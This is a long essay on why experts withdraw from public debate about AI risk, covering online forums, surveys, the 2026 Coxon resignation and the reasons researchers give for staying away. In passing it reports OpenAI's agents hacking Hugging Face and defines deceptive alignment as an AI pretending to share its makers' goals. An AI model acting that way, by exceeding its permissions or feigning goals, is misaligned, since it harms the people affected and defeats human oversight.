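# Why skilled people avoid public debate about AI risk, and which norms and formats might keep them in it

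## The public debate about AI risk and what leaving it means

The public debate about AI risk is about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. AI could make it easier to start a pandemic or cripple infrastructure, and in the extreme case it could kill everyone. For years the debate took place mainly among researchers, technology writers and the readers of a few online forums. In September 2026 it reached American television news and celebrity gossip sites. Some people who know the subject well stay out of the debate, and others joined it for a while and then left.

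### What is in dispute, and who disputes it

The participants disagree even about whether a machine could escape human control. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, thinks the fear rests on a crude idea of intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass humans. Whether such a machine could escape control then depends largely on how much power over the world intelligence alone would give it.

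The dispute about timing centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. *AI Doomer Doublethink* (2026), from the sceptical newsletter Internet of Bugs, sets out the reasoning in order to attack it. The argument is that people have improved AI, so a system better than people could improve it further, and its successor could improve it further again. The result would surpass us too quickly for anyone to stop it. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter *Interconnects*, instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up work in mathematics and software, but progress then runs into human bottlenecks and the models' own weaknesses in intuition and creativity. Proposed responses range from a global treaty halting development, through voluntary slowdowns and national regulation, to ordinary preparation for pandemics and cyberattacks.

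Most of the warnings come from safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't speak for the whole field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found that many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but it also found more opposition to that view than expected. The sample is too small to estimate how common each view is, but it shows that safety researchers disagree.

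Sceptical academics generally think AI can do harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution. They agree that governments spend far too little on defence against pandemics and cascading cyber failures, but they reject the argument that AI threatens human extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI, but not to progress itself. Researchers of AI's present harms study bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and many resent the attention that extinction receives.

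The debate also includes people who build the systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent but rates the risk from present models as low, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Lambert thinks a substantial group of staff at the leading companies share such views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. He also finds many of them out of touch. Among campaigners, PauseAI wants a treaty to stop frontier development, while industry-affiliated groups such as Leading the Future oppose regulation.

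People were already reducing the debate to two camps in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and many who worked on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) described the dispute as the start of a conflict between two identities, which it labelled Ethics (present social harms) and Alignment (future uncontrollable systems). Those on the Ethics side felt that the others belittled their expertise, drew away money and attention, and made absolute claims based on weak scientific evidence. Those on the Alignment side felt that they got pejoratives instead of arguments, and that some critics traced their concern to racism or eugenics.

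Part of the trouble was how people questioned each other. The authors had heard of Alignment people attending Ethics conferences and asking researchers there why they dismissed the risk of rogue agents. The researchers felt interrogated, though such questioning may be normal among Alignment people. The evidence is anecdotal, but an organiser who brings the two groups together should expect similar friction.

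Thorburn and his co-authors objected to the two-camp picture partly because it is false. People's views on whether intelligence can be quantified, or whether companies profit from talk of extinction, don't fit neatly under either label. They also thought the picture was dangerous, because sorting people into exclusive groups leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose unexpected agreement impresses the other side. They based that part of the warning on research into political conflict in general and on the history of climate change and Covid-19, not on measurements of the AI debate. They still considered the subject sensitive enough to thank their helpers without naming them and to withhold some references to protect individuals.

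### Where the argument takes place

Anyone can post or reply on X (formerly Twitter). Participants have to state a claim in a few sentences and then put up with readers who may be more interested in the author than in the claim.

LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI, with its own customs, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Its lead moderator calls it "a pretty particular place" in the optional LessWrong guide for new users. In the LessWrong FAQ, the site's staff encourage newcomers to read for a while before joining a discussion. A professor with thirty years in machine learning would still be a newcomer in this sense. Members vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a running score called karma. *Introduction to LessWrong Subculture* warns that people who take part without the background will probably be lost, and is meant to spare them a run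 of downvotes.

The Alignment Forum is for technical safety research, and only approved members can post there directly. Its team set the standard for content at what one would mention to a colleague in the lab, expected membership to grow slowly, and in August 2021 made it easier for outsiders to submit work. According to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, every new post automatically appears on LessWrong, so members who write for specialists also reach a wider readership.

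A third venue of this type is the EA Forum, run by members of effective altruism, a movement that applies evidence and calculation to doing good. According to the EA Forum manual, users don't need karma to post, comment or vote, and they can vote separately on whether they appreciate a comment and whether they agree with it. Only the first vote counts towards the writer's karma, so in principle a dissenter can be unpopular and keep a good score. The moderators still suggest, in the EA Forum's *New?*, that a first contribution probably shouldn't be a post, because the norms take time to learn.

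A researcher who argues well on paper might reasonably want to avoid podcasts and live debates, which call for different skills. In August 2026, one guest on Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates* talked for more than an hour and a half. The running order of Shapira's episode with Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, includes a segment in which Vassar psychoanalyses the host. Audiences also judge speakers' appearance. After Yudkowsky's $10,000 debate with an anonymous AI director, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) included one segment on why Yudkowsky had worn steampunk clothes and another on YouTube comments such as "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged".

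Newspapers and magazines want a finished argument written for general readers. *The Dispatch*, an American magazine, runs a series that pairs two writers with opposing views. Aaron MacLean's *Not Letting AI Master Us*, published there, argues against excessive optimism about AI. Writers have time to think, but they must first interest an editor.

### Incivility and weak argument

People who complain about the debate often fail to distinguish incivility from poor argument. Incivility means insults, mockery, threats and accusations of bad motive. Argumentative quality is the degree to which contributors state claims precisely, answer what their opponents actually said and give reasons that others can check.

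One example of incivility is the short seller Steven Balik's name for Yudkowsky, "esotererrorist". Shapira asked him about it in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, an episode recorded in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Balik defended the name on the ground that Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes. Debate can also be polite but low in quality. Lambert criticises a habit among people who worry about AI of using "existential risk" to mean very different things, which leaves listeners with no claim to check even when the speaker is courteous.

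Sharp criticism of a claim can be useful in public debate. On LessWrong, one commenter called *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* very poor and objected to its rhetorical moves, while another demanded to know what its technological forecasts were. The critic who wrote the essay may not have enjoyed this, but a good forum should produce demands for forecasts.

Mockery can also contain an argument. Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to drone bloggers paid to worry about superintelligent dogs sprouting thumbs. Greenwood uses the comparison to make a reasonable point about expertise, that drone regulators relied on aviation engineers who had spent years working on realistic accidents. A moderator who removed the piece for its tone would remove that point too.

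### The debate in autumn 2026

In March 2026, Dean Ball wrote in *2023*, an essay explaining why he is not a "doomer", that the stakes were already higher and the rhetoric shriller than three years before. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who soften their language for the press express the same fear in private.

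Others had left with similar warnings, among them William Saunders of OpenAI, who testified to a US Senate committee in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. None reached as large an audience as Coxon. The newsletter Understanding AI counted more than 170 million views of Coxon's post and interviews on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Coxon's qualification received less attention. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that he feared systems that improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

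Narayanan and Kapoor offer two reasons why this warning drew public attention. Safety advocates had been waiting for a news hook, and the public learned that many executives put a high probability on doom and race ahead regardless. An incident in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had drawn comparatively little notice. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people inside AI overestimate public interest. In Gallup polls, only about half a per cent of respondents name AI as the most important issue. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's salience rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. These findings are compatible, since a large rise from a very low base may still leave AI far down the list.

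Almost at once, a counter-story spread that the warnings were a "psyop", a manipulation staged to frighten the public for the benefit of the companies or the political left. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keywords to collect over 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the charge that effective altruism is a doomer cult. Posts in all nine categories spiked straight after the resignation. He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Johnston writes from the safety side. He also picked accounts because they were pushing the story, so his figures don't show what share of all sceptics have such ties. He names several vocal critics with no known link to the industry and concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

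The evidence about Coxon himself counts against the charge of a marketing stunt. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* beforehand and probably asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, which Lambert regards as normal practice rather than a conspiracy. Several factions nevertheless attacked Coxon personally, using his account's metadata and details of his life. None of this shows whether his forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hardly anyone considers that the warnings may be sincere but wrong.

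The journalist Jesse Singal made a related complaint in late September. His *Will AI Kill You?* describes three kinds of "silly" argument that he saw becoming endemic among the many new voices in the debate. The first is the Weirdo Argument, which dismisses warnings because the people who give them are odd. His example is a *New York Times* column in which Newport explained apocalyptic talk as the way Rationalists (the movement around Yudkowsky) always think about AI, and contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal answers that strange habits are no evidence against a claim, and that Huang has more to lose from public alarm than almost anyone. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows people in the movement, but his reply holds regardless of who makes it, and it protects sceptics as well. Josh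 May's *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* applies the same rule to critics of AI, arguing that attributing an argument to motivated reasoning does not refute it.

People whose views fall between the two extremes face the most pressure. Lambert takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously but considers total extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He describes the path open to people who hold both views as very narrow, and says he feels exposed as a supporter of openly released models. This is the account of one person, who still writes publicly.

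### Degrees of withdrawal

Withdrawing from the debate means no longer taking part in public discussion, taking part much less, moving to private channels, or declining a particular format. Coxon's resignation is not an example, because he left a company and his resignation post brought him into the debate.

The mildest way to leave the debate is to decline a format. Pinker turned down a live debate with Alexander but kept arguing in print, at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026). Keeping to private channels can mean speaking frankly with colleagues and carefully to everyone else, as the executives Coxon describes do, if he is right about them. At the far end, the programmer Glyph told readers of *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now* that the conversation wasn't over but that he had little to add. He was writing about generative AI in general, so he illustrates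 this kind of leaving but isn't a case from the risk debate.

Silence alone is a poor sign that someone has left the debate. Ball apologised in March 2026 for a gap of a few weeks in his newsletter, which he put down to a stressful month and a lack of time. Someone who only counted posts might have concluded that he had left. People can also stay quiet as a strategy. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the founders of the AI safety field avoided public attention because they feared setting off a race to superintelligence.

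Anyone who runs a forum, a conference or a debate therefore needs to know who is leaving and why before deciding what to change. A speaker who dislikes stages needs a different format, but that won't help someone who fears losing their job or is tired of answering the same bad argument. There is little direct evidence about AI experts. Most of it is testimony from people who chose to explain their reasons, the larger studies cover other groups, and few people have tested remedies within the AI debate.

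## Reasons experts give for staying away

In 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, attended a retreat with many alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He found that the vast majority wrote little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, but he didn't get the chance to ask them why. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019) therefore lists his guesses, based on his own experience and what he called folk psychology, and suggests that the LessWrong team run a survey. The post is useful mainly because researchers and other readers replied with their own reasons.

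Most of Dai's guesses concern how posting feels. Harsh criticism and downvotes are unpleasant, but people may also mind getting no replies, or fewer upvotes than they think they deserve. They can feel that they have lost an argument if readers upvote the other side more, or feel ignored if their opponent stops answering. Dai also thought that private conversation was more collaborative, that writing took more effort than talking, and that the wait between replies put people off. He later added the fear of leaving a public record of being wrong.

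Dai noted that people differ in how much these things bother them, so a forum unpleasant enough to deter thick-skinned people who write badly will also deter some thin-skinned people who write well. He suggested being less critical of new users and turning off downvotes on the Alignment Forum. He also wanted pairs of people to be able to hold a live discussion and publish it as a single item, with votes going equally to both.

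The researchers didn't seem to have gone to a rival forum. Dai said many of them knew of LessWrong and read at least some of it. When someone asked where else the discussion might be happening, he could name only a quiet private mailing list run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

Dai lists harsh criticism first, but the people who replied said little about it. This is only weak evidence that harshness matters less than he feared, because anyone it had driven off LessWrong was unlikely to come back and answer a post there.

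### Too few people with the same outlook

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest reply. His main complaint was that most of the audience started from assumptions he didn't share. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint", after Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then "viewpoint X" because he couldn't define them exactly. He said people with this viewpoint concentrate on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which give each possible outcome a numerical score. They want every idea to connect, by a chain of logical steps, to a full solution to AI safety. They also value precision over robustness to errors and look hard for ways a system could fail. Shah considered much of this reasonable in moderation. He disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and on maximising expected utility.

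He saw the imbalance in the votes, the posts and the comments. The third chapter of his long series on how machines might learn human values presented the view he wanted to get across, and he wrote the first two largely to help people with viewpoint X see why someone might hold it. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of what came before it. He also looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, left out the newsletters and a retrospective, and judged that all the rest came from viewpoint X. The count is rough, because he sorted the posts alone and used a category he admitted he couldn't define. Another researcher went through the forum's member list and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

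Shah also felt obliged to answer critics who held the viewpoint he disagreed with, and he did so even though he thought it fairly likely that their criticism wouldn't help him. Dai advised him not to feel obliged, but Shah said that this was hard in practice. Another commenter said it was hard because bystanders may take silence to mean that the author has no good answer, so authors reply for their sake. A third commenter compared the experience to discussing how a shade of green affects the way an object looks with someone who insists that green doesn't exist.

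A rule against insults would not have helped Shah, because none of this is incivility. He thought the forum would appeal to him more if it had more researchers with other outlooks, but he wasn't sure that recruiting them was a good idea overall. He believed he understood viewpoint X very well, yet he still found it difficult to have productive discussions with people who held it. He also knew of machine learning researchers who cared about safety and had deliberately chosen not to engage with that viewpoint. He didn't expect that asking the existing audience to take other views more seriously would help much, because people who try to reconstruct someone else's position often get it wrong by including things that person doesn't believe.

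Shah did talk with people who shared or understood his outlook, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Dai wished those conversations took place online so that he and others could follow them. An expert who is absent from a forum may be arguing regularly somewhere else and feel no need for another venue.

### The effort of writing in public

During one discussion on the Alignment Forum, Shah and the researcher Alex Turner switched from long comments to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster. This is one participant's impression of one conversation, but he identified which features of private chat had helped.

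The chat helped him mostly because answers came at once. Privacy and the small text box helped somewhat, because in public comments he felt he had to respond in depth and justify himself. In the chat he could state things without justification, as long as Turner understood them, and explain only the points on which they disagreed. The absence of other speakers made no difference to him. Judging by his account, an organiser who stops other people from interrupting two experts, but still makes the experts write long public comments, would miss most of the benefit.

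The speed made the conversation hard for everyone else to follow. Shah called it uniquely bad for newcomers and doubted that he would understand it himself if he reread it two months later. He later published a summary, which preserved the result but didn't show readers how the two men reached it. Dai regretted the loss of such transcripts, because readers could have asked questions, caught errors both sides were making, and learned from the example how to argue.

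The researcher who had checked the membership list also complained about the effort of writing comments and posts. He felt that readers expected comments to be very clear and easy to read. He found posts even more daunting because he thought many readers judged them against the prose of writers like Yudkowsky and Alexander, when they should have read them as informal conversation between researchers. He added that the quality of debate on the topics he cared about was much worse online than in person, which makes the effort harder to justify.

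Others feared that a quick comment would hurt their reputation. One pointed out that listeners forgive a small error in a short conversation, while a hasty comment stays on the page and makes its author look careless. Another found it hard to write for readers of unknown background on a site where the norm was to keep referring to posts indefinitely.

One reader jokingly suggested hiring a secretary to take notes on researchers' conversations, so that the researchers could blame the secretary if something later turned out to make no sense. This would address both the labour of writing and the fear of being wrong in public. The objection was that anyone who understands the subject well enough to summarise it well probably has, or soon will have, more important work to do.

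Some people prefer writing to talking. One commenter found that discussing a technical subject in person took more time and energy than writing about it. He suspected that the people missing from the forum were those who don't like to sit alone and write out their thoughts carefully. If he is right, a written forum selects for temperament as well as knowledge, and making it more polite won't bring in the missing people.

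### Votes and status

The same researcher's first reason for mostly staying out was karma, the score LessWrong users get from each other's votes. He thought votes influenced him unconsciously and pulled his sense of what was worth researching towards the site's average taste, which he didn't rate highly. He would rather the field gained people who found their own way into the subject than people who followed what was popular on LessWrong.

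He also disliked the way the Alignment Forum fits into LessWrong. Members have a badge and a separate karma score, and outsiders must apply to join. He thinks this marks members as officially approved experts, and that people can't help noticing differences in status. He said this wasn't his main reason, but it still matters for organisers because the badge was meant to help specialists see which contributions came from other specialists.

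Other users have described how strongly votes affect them. One recalled that a single day at minus two felt worse than many days at plus 20 or 30 felt good. Another hid every score on the EA Forum, found the site much more pleasant, and guessed that most people in the same position would stop posting. A member of the LessWrong team had reservations about hiding scores because he considered downvotes important feedback, particularly for new users, and thought that people who reliably attract them should generally change how they comment. But a score that helps a careless newcomer improve may also push an independent researcher towards the majority view, and voters can't choose which effect their votes have.

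Persistent nitpicking has also driven some people out. One anonymous user with more than seven years on the EA Forum has more or less stopped posting, for the reasons Duncan Sabien gave in an essay on the subject.

### Alex Turner's departure from LessWrong

Turner, the researcher Shah had moved to private chat with, later became one of the best-known people to leave LessWrong. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, written in late 2024, he said that he no longer wanted to be on the site and that LessWrong and parts of the rationality community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He left most of the explanation for another time. He copied all 120 of his posts to his own website, where he didn't plan to allow comments, and invited readers to email him.

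Turner did make one specific complaint in the announcement, about loose analogies in the community's arguments about AI risk, such as reasoning from how evolution shaped humans to how training will shape an AI. He argued that such an analogy works only if both processes share the relevant mechanism, and that people often didn't say what the mechanism was. He offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy without a mechanism in anything he wrote after July 2022.

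Turner had given more detail in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a thread where LessWrong asked its users for feedback. He wrote that he slightly dreaded logging on and saw a lot of groupthink, although he thought the atmosphere had improved in the previous year or two. He was frustrated that people so rarely made bets or numerical predictions about existential risk. He also worried that he would lose goodwill with the moderators for saying all this. He thought commenters mostly defended what they already believed and seldom changed their minds about anything important.

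A researcher who had argued with Turner about deceptive alignment (the possibility that an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals) offered a kinder explanation. He said they had both spent years on the question, so neither was likely to change his view after a short exchange of comments. He thought the only good way to discuss such questions was privately and in person, but he ranked LessWrong among the least bad alternatives and thought X substantially worse on every point Turner had raised. On X, he said, easy put-downs did well and people became more polarised, whereas LessWrong still sometimes rewarded nuance. Turner agreed that LessWrong was better than X overall but thought it worse in many ways than other communities.

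About a year later, Turner reconsidered the kinder explanation and rejected it. He recalled that within two weeks in 2022, he had dropped the entire view of alignment he had spent four years building, mostly because of arguments another researcher, Quintin Pope, had made in shared Google documents. Another time, he gave up a belief within ten minutes because of a sentence in a technical paper. He was also ready to abandon his own theory when an experiment seemed to contradict it, until he found that he had plotted the data incorrectly. He concluded that people in comment sections try hard not to look wrong and forget that they are supposed to be looking for the truth.

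His examples show that a person can change his mind quickly without a long face-to-face conversation, but not that he would have done so in front of an audience. The exchange with Pope took place in documents rather than in a public comment thread, and the other two times he was thinking alone. The examples fit Shah's experience with private chat fairly well. Two people who want to understand each other can probably do so in writing if they don't also have to perform for readers.

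Turner hasn't left LessWrong completely. His profile still says that he doesn't use the site much any more, but in August and September 2026 he posted there about containing AI agents, advertised a mentoring programme and argued with other users. He also admitted that he had misjudged part of his 2022 work on whether AI systems come to seek reward. A count of active accounts would therefore miss his withdrawal, and anyone relying on his announcement would think he had gone.

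### Objecting to the question

Other experts stay out of an exercise because they think its question is the wrong one. In early 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 researchers who had presented or published at leading AI venues. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, so roughly one in seven took part.

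Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading its questions. He said many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked other parts of the survey, but he doubted that most respondents were assessing each risk and benefit carefully, as he wanted experts to do.

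Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how that would happen, and he feared this would distract people from more urgent problems. He may well decline next time, but response figures wouldn't show this because they count him as a respondent.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that AI researchers have an important part in the conversation and that at least one survey ought to ask whether most of them see an existential risk. That is a good reason to ask. It is reasonable to have people suppose that a technology arrives and then estimate what follows, as long as everyone who repeats the answer also states the supposition. Dietterich had some reason to doubt that they would. Headlines reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe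 out humanity, although the question had also covered outcomes in which humans survive without power.

Dietterich declined the survey and explained why to a journalist, much as Pinker turned down a live debate and kept arguing in print. The survey's organisers might have kept Dietterich by asking some sceptics to help draft the questions, but softer language in the invitation would have made no difference.

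### Old hype, money and time

Some reasons come from the field's culture and history rather than from how people behave in the debate. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist* in April 2023, David Krueger wrote that after ten years in the field he thought these were the main reasons more experts weren't speaking up about the danger. AI had gone through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their concerns as science fiction.

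On this account, a researcher who talks about extinction may sound like the people who embarrassed the field in the past. As an example of the wider stigma, Krueger also cites the White House press secretary, who couldn't help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

Krueger, who wants other AI researchers to share his alarm, says they often stay silent because they don't know the arguments for existential risk. He bases this on experience, not measurement, and some of his colleagues may know the arguments, find them weak and see no point in saying so. His own history partly supports him. He knew the arguments before 2012 but assumed that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry, so their silence reassured him for a time. An organiser who wants to hear from silent researchers has to find out whether they already know the arguments,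 because a clear introduction may help those who don't but will only annoy those who do.

Fear of losing funding is harder to document. The researchers who answered Dai didn't mention it, but anyone who feared for a grant would be unwise to say so in public. Accusations about funding are more visible. Critics of the AI Impacts survey pointed out that the organisation had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, and suggested that this might have influenced the questions. Grace replied that such criticism was probably hard to head off, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. No researcher has reported staying silent for this reason, but the critics' behaviour suggests that a researcher who takes money from any side of this debate can expect similar suspicion, and may reasonably decide to say nothing. Employers can also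 prevent people from speaking, as when several organisations refused to let interested staff share their positions in a published set of discussions.

The evidence for lack of time is much stronger. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract people who get less email or have a stronger wish to be heard, and that these tend to be more junior researchers. She offered no figures, but if she is right, the replies may not represent the views of the field.

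Several people who answered Dai thought posting on forums often wasn't worth it. One rarely commented because an hour of conversation in person seemed to add more value than an hour of writing. Another saw no benefit in arguing with strangers online when he could talk to friends. A third sometimes held back because he would then check obsessively for replies. By contrast, a reader who worked mostly alone wanted more comments, though he wasn't surprised that people who could meet colleagues at retreats didn't bother to post.

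If experts stay away because they gain nothing by taking part, organisers can try to make it more rewarding. In a companion post, *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Dai argued that commenting on other people's posts might be a productive way to do research, and that organisations could support the researchers who do it well with money or recognition. He knew of no organisation that explicitly did so.

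### Why absence alone proves no cause

Knowing who has gone quiet doesn't establish why, and observers may blame whatever they dislike about the forum. In 2025, *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's running page of short posts, listed eleven well-known authors who seemed to have become less active. They included Yudkowsky, Alexander, Turner, Pope and Dai, and Dai by then hadn't written a post for over a year. sunwillrise felt that the site had lost something these writers used to provide, and suspected that one persistent critic had played a small part in that loss.

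Problems with the list emerged almost at once. One of the eleven had said an official goodbye, but it was an April Fool's joke and he was still posting. Another, the essayist gwern, replied that the critic's comments weren't the reason he posted so little. The critic had probably contributed indirectly, by working on gwern's own website and making it a more attractive place to write. Gwern could design each page there to suit the text, and every piece he wrote helped to build the site up. He had more ideas for essays than he could use and got less out of arguing than he once did. LessWrong had also come to focus more narrowly on AI, which left little room for work like his eleven or so pages on cat psychology. He didn't think any new feature could get him to write mainly for LessWrong again.

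Money is another reason to stay away. By gwern's estimate, Alexander earns about half a million dollars a year from his newsletter, or several thousand dollars a post. He would need an unusual reason to give his essays to a forum instead. Another user thought LessWrong was part of a wider move from open forums to private group chats.

Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, proposed checking any explanation for why writers leave against how many would have left anyway. Most people don't keep up a blog for ten years, because their circumstances change and they find other things to do. Pace guessed that most of the popular accounts on Twitter and Reddit weren't big a decade ago either. His comparison is the right place to start, although he has an interest in the answer and offered no figures. A forum might lose half its leading writers in a decade and still do no worse than others. To show that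 hostility was to blame, an organiser would have to find that people left faster than they leave comparable forums, or that those who met more hostility left sooner.

One participant in the discussion suggested that it would be clear evidence against the critic if several notable former contributors said publicly that he was one of their reasons for stopping. But some people who leave would rather not start another quarrel, so public statements aren't enough. Private interviews would reach more of them, and would be more informative if the interviewer asked people who stayed the same questions. If both groups complain equally about rudeness, rudeness probably doesn't explain why only some of them left.

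### Causes, witnesses and remedies

Except where the table notes otherwise, the people quoted here are describing their own reasons for staying away. The remedies are based on their complaints, and none of these people had tested them.

| Cause | Witnesses | Remedy it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people share one's outlook | Shah | Invite several people with that outlook together, or publish discussions they already hold elsewhere |
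| Feeling obliged to answer unhelpful comments | Shah | A quick way to close an exchange, and a norm that silence concedes nothing |
| Public writing takes too much effort | Shah and others who replied to Dai | Live or private conversation, followed by a summary that someone else writes |
| Votes and badges distort judgement | A researcher who replied to Dai | Scores that users can hide, and more written feedback |
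| Weak or uncharitable argument | Turner | Higher standards of evidence, with numerical predictions where possible |
| Persistent nitpicking | An anonymous EA Forum user who reposted Sabien's essay | Moderation of how people criticise |
| Objection to how a question is framed | Dietterich and van Erven, in Scientific American | Sceptics help to draft the questions |
| Stigma left by earlier hype | Krueger, speaking of his colleagues | A technical introduction to the arguments from someone the field respects |
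| Fear of losing funding | No first-hand witness | Anonymity, or a public promise from funders not to punish dissent |
| Employers refuse permission | Organisers of a published discussion, speaking of the researchers they invited | Ways to contribute without speaking for the employer |
| No time, or nothing to gain | Mitchell, in Scientific American, and others who replied to Dai | Shorter tasks, payment or professional credit |
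| Better places to write | gwern, replying to sunwillrise | None for the writer who has moved on; look for new writers |

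## How hostility and weak arguments change who remains

When an expert leaves a forum, the experts who stay have a little less reason to visit it. Some of them may then leave too, including people who could have put up with the hostility. This claim rests mostly on theory and anecdotes from other online groups, so an organiser should treat it as a possibility to check.

### Why hostility might cost skilled people most

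Skilled people usually have better uses for their time. An AI researcher who spends an evening answering strangers gives up an evening of research, or of talk with colleagues who already know the background. An enthusiast gives up less, so even if both dislike a rude thread equally, the researcher is more likely to leave. Campaigners whose job is to argue in public are one exception.

Weak arguments add to the burden of taking part because a false claim often takes less work to make than to refute. Anyone can write "half of AI experts think AI will kill us all" in a few seconds, but correcting it requires knowing what the AI Impacts survey asked and what half its respondents answered. The claim may then appear in another thread the next day.

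Weak arguments don't always take more effort to answer than to make. A single counterexample can refute a sweeping claim, and someone who has written a good correction can link to it later. Good questions also take far less effort to ask than to answer. A one-line question about the mechanism behind a forecast may take days to answer, and the debate is better for it. So an organiser can't identify bad comments by how much effort they demand from experts.

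Only people who know the subject can write most of these corrections. When one of them leaves, the others have more to correct and one fewer person worth reading, so they have less reason to stay.

### Who leaves first

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggested that a group under strain loses its moderates much as a trapped cloud of atoms loses its fastest atoms. Physicists can cool the cloud by letting those atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. After a cult's prophecy fails, the first to leave are probably the relative sceptics, who had been holding the fanatics back. The group is then more fanatical on average, even if nobody still in it has changed their mind. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example* credits Russell Hardin with proposing the mechanism earlier under another name.

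Yudkowsky's example closest to a hostile forum is a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. A small faction insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the rest stopped posting, and the list shifted substantially to the left. This is Yudkowsky's recollection, without figures, and he doubted the faction had planned the shift.

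The idea fits AI risk badly, though, because moderates and experts are different people. Some of the most knowledgeable participants hold extreme views, so a forum could lose its moderates and keep its level of skill. A group can also become more extreme without losing anyone. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who deliberate together often end up with stronger versions of the views they started with. An organiser who sees opinions harden on a forum would therefore have to check whether members had left before blaming departures.

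Xianhang Zhang (2010), in *Social Software Sundays #2*, applied the idea of evaporative cooling to the quality of a community's contributors. In his account, the most valuable contributors leave when they realise the community no longer serves them. This lowers the average quality, so the next most valuable become disappointed and leave too. Eventually, the people who remain can't tell that the group is mediocre. Zhang mainly blames open entry, because people below the group's average have the most to gain from joining. He based his argument on events he had attended around San Francisco, without measuring anything, and assumed that everyone would rank contributors in much the same order. Shah complained that the Alignment Forum's audience valued different things from him, which is a different problem from a decline in quality.

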